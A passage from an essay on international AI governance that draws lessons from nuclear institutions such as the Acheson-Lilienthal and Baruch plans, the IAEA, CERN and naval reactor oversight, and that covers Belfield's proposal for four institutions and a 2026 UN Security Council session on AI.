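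The same uranium and many of the same plants can serve power stations or bombs, so if governments owned them, inspectors would have to work out what each government intended. To avoid this, the Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have given a new international authority sole ownership of uranium mines and the most dangerous plants. Anyone else who owned one would be breaking the rules, whatever they said it was for. Countries could run less dangerous reactors under licence. The authority would also do its own research, because its designers doubted that good scientists would join an organisation that only policed other people's work.

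Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first and would not give up its veto. It was also secretly building its own bomb, and the plan would have required it to stop and to admit foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs. Excessive secrecy and American domestic politics also contributed to the plan's failure, according to the studies that Hatz reviews.

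The plan's reasoning about inspection is still useful. If only an international body could train AI models above a certain size, inspectors would not need to know what a secret data centre was computing, because its existence would prove a violation. However, a uranium bomb needs a certain amount of uranium no matter how clever its designers are, while better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. The limit would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would eventually have to look for much smaller sites.

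### What the IAEA offers in return for inspection

President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal led to the bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which countries could get help with civil nuclear technology, including its uses in medicine and agriculture, if they accepted checks that they were not making nuclear weapons.

In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson consider the International Atomic Energy Agency one of the most effective international organisations and a good model for AI. They attribute its effectiveness to its technical skill, laboratories and independent staff. In 2003 its director told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, although the American government was arguing for war on the opposite assumption. Backovsky and Bryson accept that the world cannot wait as long for an AI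 agency as it did for a nuclear one.

Sharing nuclear technology also risked helping countries build weapons. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. An AI agency could avoid part of this problem by giving governments access to a model through accounts it could close, rather than giving them the weights. Poorer countries might still object to depending on a service that others could switch off.

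The IAEA's larger weakness as a model is that its bargain does not cover reactor safety. The agency's safety standards bind its own operations and the projects it assists, but governments can otherwise choose whether to adopt them. After Fukushima, the agency's director, Yukiya Amano, suggested that international experts check one in ten of the world's reactors over three years. Governments agreed only to a plan that encouraged them to invite such reviews. Switzerland then proposed changing the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require safety improvements at existing plants as well as new ones. The United States and others opposed the change, and in 2015 governments adopted a nonbinding declaration instead. In September 2022 the agency stationed experts at Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian troops had seized, but the experts could only report damage and danger and had no power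 to order the troops to leave.

Governments have reasons to accept weapons inspections more readily than binding safety orders. Accepting inspections gives a country some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs, but accepting safety orders may force it to close an expensive plant when much of the benefit goes to people elsewhere. An AI agency would face the same reluctance if it tried to stop a country's leading company from training a model.

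### Four institutions for AI

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge tries to overcome this reluctance with access to chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that governments could build in stages:

- National regulators would assess large training runs in advance and might eventually have to approve them.
- An International AI Agency would check national rules and help countries share AI's benefits.
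- A Secure Chips Agreement would stop the most advanced chips from going to countries that the agency had not certified.
- The United States and its allies would train frontier models together, in partnership with companies.

The chip agreement is the most promising part, because it gives countries a reason to join. It resembles the trade restrictions that helped protect the ozone layer. Belfield notes that each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has six to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. But he assumes that AI progress will keep depending on ever more computing power, and accepts that the case for his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms or training spread over many sites changed that. Horowitz and Kahn's evidence of smuggling and Chinese investment is another reason to doubt that chip controls would last.

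The plan also needs a strong American regulator from the start. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, President Biden's order on reporting large training runs was still in force, but President Trump revoked it four months later. An international agency cannot certify American rules if there are none, and other countries are unlikely to accept inspections that the leading country refuses.

Belfield's proposed agency would both share benefits and check safety. These duties conflict less than those of the Atomic Energy Commission did, because members get access to the technology in return for accepting the checks. The agency might still hesitate to accuse an important member for fear that the member would leave. Governments could reduce this risk by letting inspectors publish their findings without the approval of the officials who distribute the benefits.

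### A CERN for AI

Others take CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. In 1953, twelve governments signed the treaty that created it. Barrett uses it to show how a best-shot good can get funding when the research is too expensive for one country but worthwhile for several together.

The phrase "CERN for AI" can mean a joint laboratory for safety research or a joint project to build the most powerful models. CERN is a much better model for the safety laboratory. Its founding treaty requires it to publish its results and forbids it from doing military work. A safety laboratory could follow those rules for much of its work, but a laboratory that published the weights of a dangerous frontier model would create the risk it was supposed to control. A frontier project would also need far more money than CERN, which spends well over a billion dollars a year. Belfield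 expects the data centre for one frontier training run in 2030 to require hundreds of billions of dollars in investment.

Governments can own AI models without competing at the frontier. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model they had trained on a public supercomputer, along with its weights and details of its training data. Scientists can study it more fully than a company's private model. But it is far less capable than the best private models, so owning it gives the public no control over the systems that might cause a catastrophe.

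### The case against a public frontier project

Belfield argues that a frontier project led by the United States and its allies would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than one run by a technology company or a single country. It would also reduce the number of developers, which should help if careful operation is a weakest-link good. Careful developers might no longer have to match the pace of a careless rival.

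The most serious objection to treating advanced AI as a public good is that it would concentrate power. A government with the only frontier models could use them to watch its citizens or break into other countries' networks, and voters might find it harder to remove. Sharing control among several allies would help, especially if each could veto dangerous uses, but it would not reassure China, which would see its rivals pooling their resources. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last, after the project has absorbed the remaining projects. Baruch's proposal had the same weakness, because it asked the Soviet Union to trust a system while the United States kept its advantage.

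Secrecy is harder to avoid. A project that moved frontier training to a few guarded sites would help prevent theft, but it could also hide accidents, as happened at Hanford. Governments could keep weights and training methods secret while publishing incident reports and safety test results. But they would be tempted to withhold embarrassing findings, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether officials had redacted something to protect national security or their own careers.

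A government that both owned and regulated the project could also lack an outside critic. This is not inevitable, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the reactors of the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority. But governments often exempt their most sensitive work. The NRC does not license the US Navy's reactors or most of the Department of Energy's.

The best counterexample is the US Navy, which has run reactors at sea since 1955 without a known reactor accident. A single office controls the reactors' design, crew training and inspection. Its director serves for eight years, so commanders who want a ship at sea cannot easily remove a director who gets in their way. This shows a state can police itself well if the people responsible for safety have enough authority. But the navy has long experience with reactors whose physics it understands, and much of its record is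 secret. A new AI project would lack that experience and understanding, so it would need outside inspectors with security clearance and the power to stop a training run.

### What AI executives asked of the United Nations

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI could threaten humanity as a whole (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common testing standards. ABC News reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast, accurate incident reports and secure channels for sharing them. Both men said that companies should not make the most important decisions alone, and warned against letting one company or country control AI.

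The executives were asking governments to help provide safety, not to take over their companies. These positions are consistent, because public rules can protect people from a privately owned technology. The arrangement also suits the companies. They would keep their models and profits, and governments would pay for much of the safety checking unless developers had to pay fees, as reactor owners do.

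The American government took almost the opposite position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States wanted its partners to "share in the benefits" of AI, but rejected any new global structure to constrain it. This position keeps the sharing of benefits from Atoms for Peace but drops the inspections that came with it. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that the world should regulate AI as it had once regulated the atom, and Britain promised to make AI safety central to its 2027 G20 presidency. But the council cannot impose rules on the United States or China, because each can veto its resolutions.

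An agreement between those two countries may be easier to reach. Barrett explains that a threat to stop cooperating is more believable when only two countries are involved. If one of a hundred countries breaks an agreement, the other 99 may harm themselves by abandoning it, so they often do nothing. When there are only two, neither has much reason to continue once the other stops. Shortly before the council met, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said American and Chinese officials had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Each government could withhold its reports if the other stopped sending them, though such a system would not restrain either country's developers.
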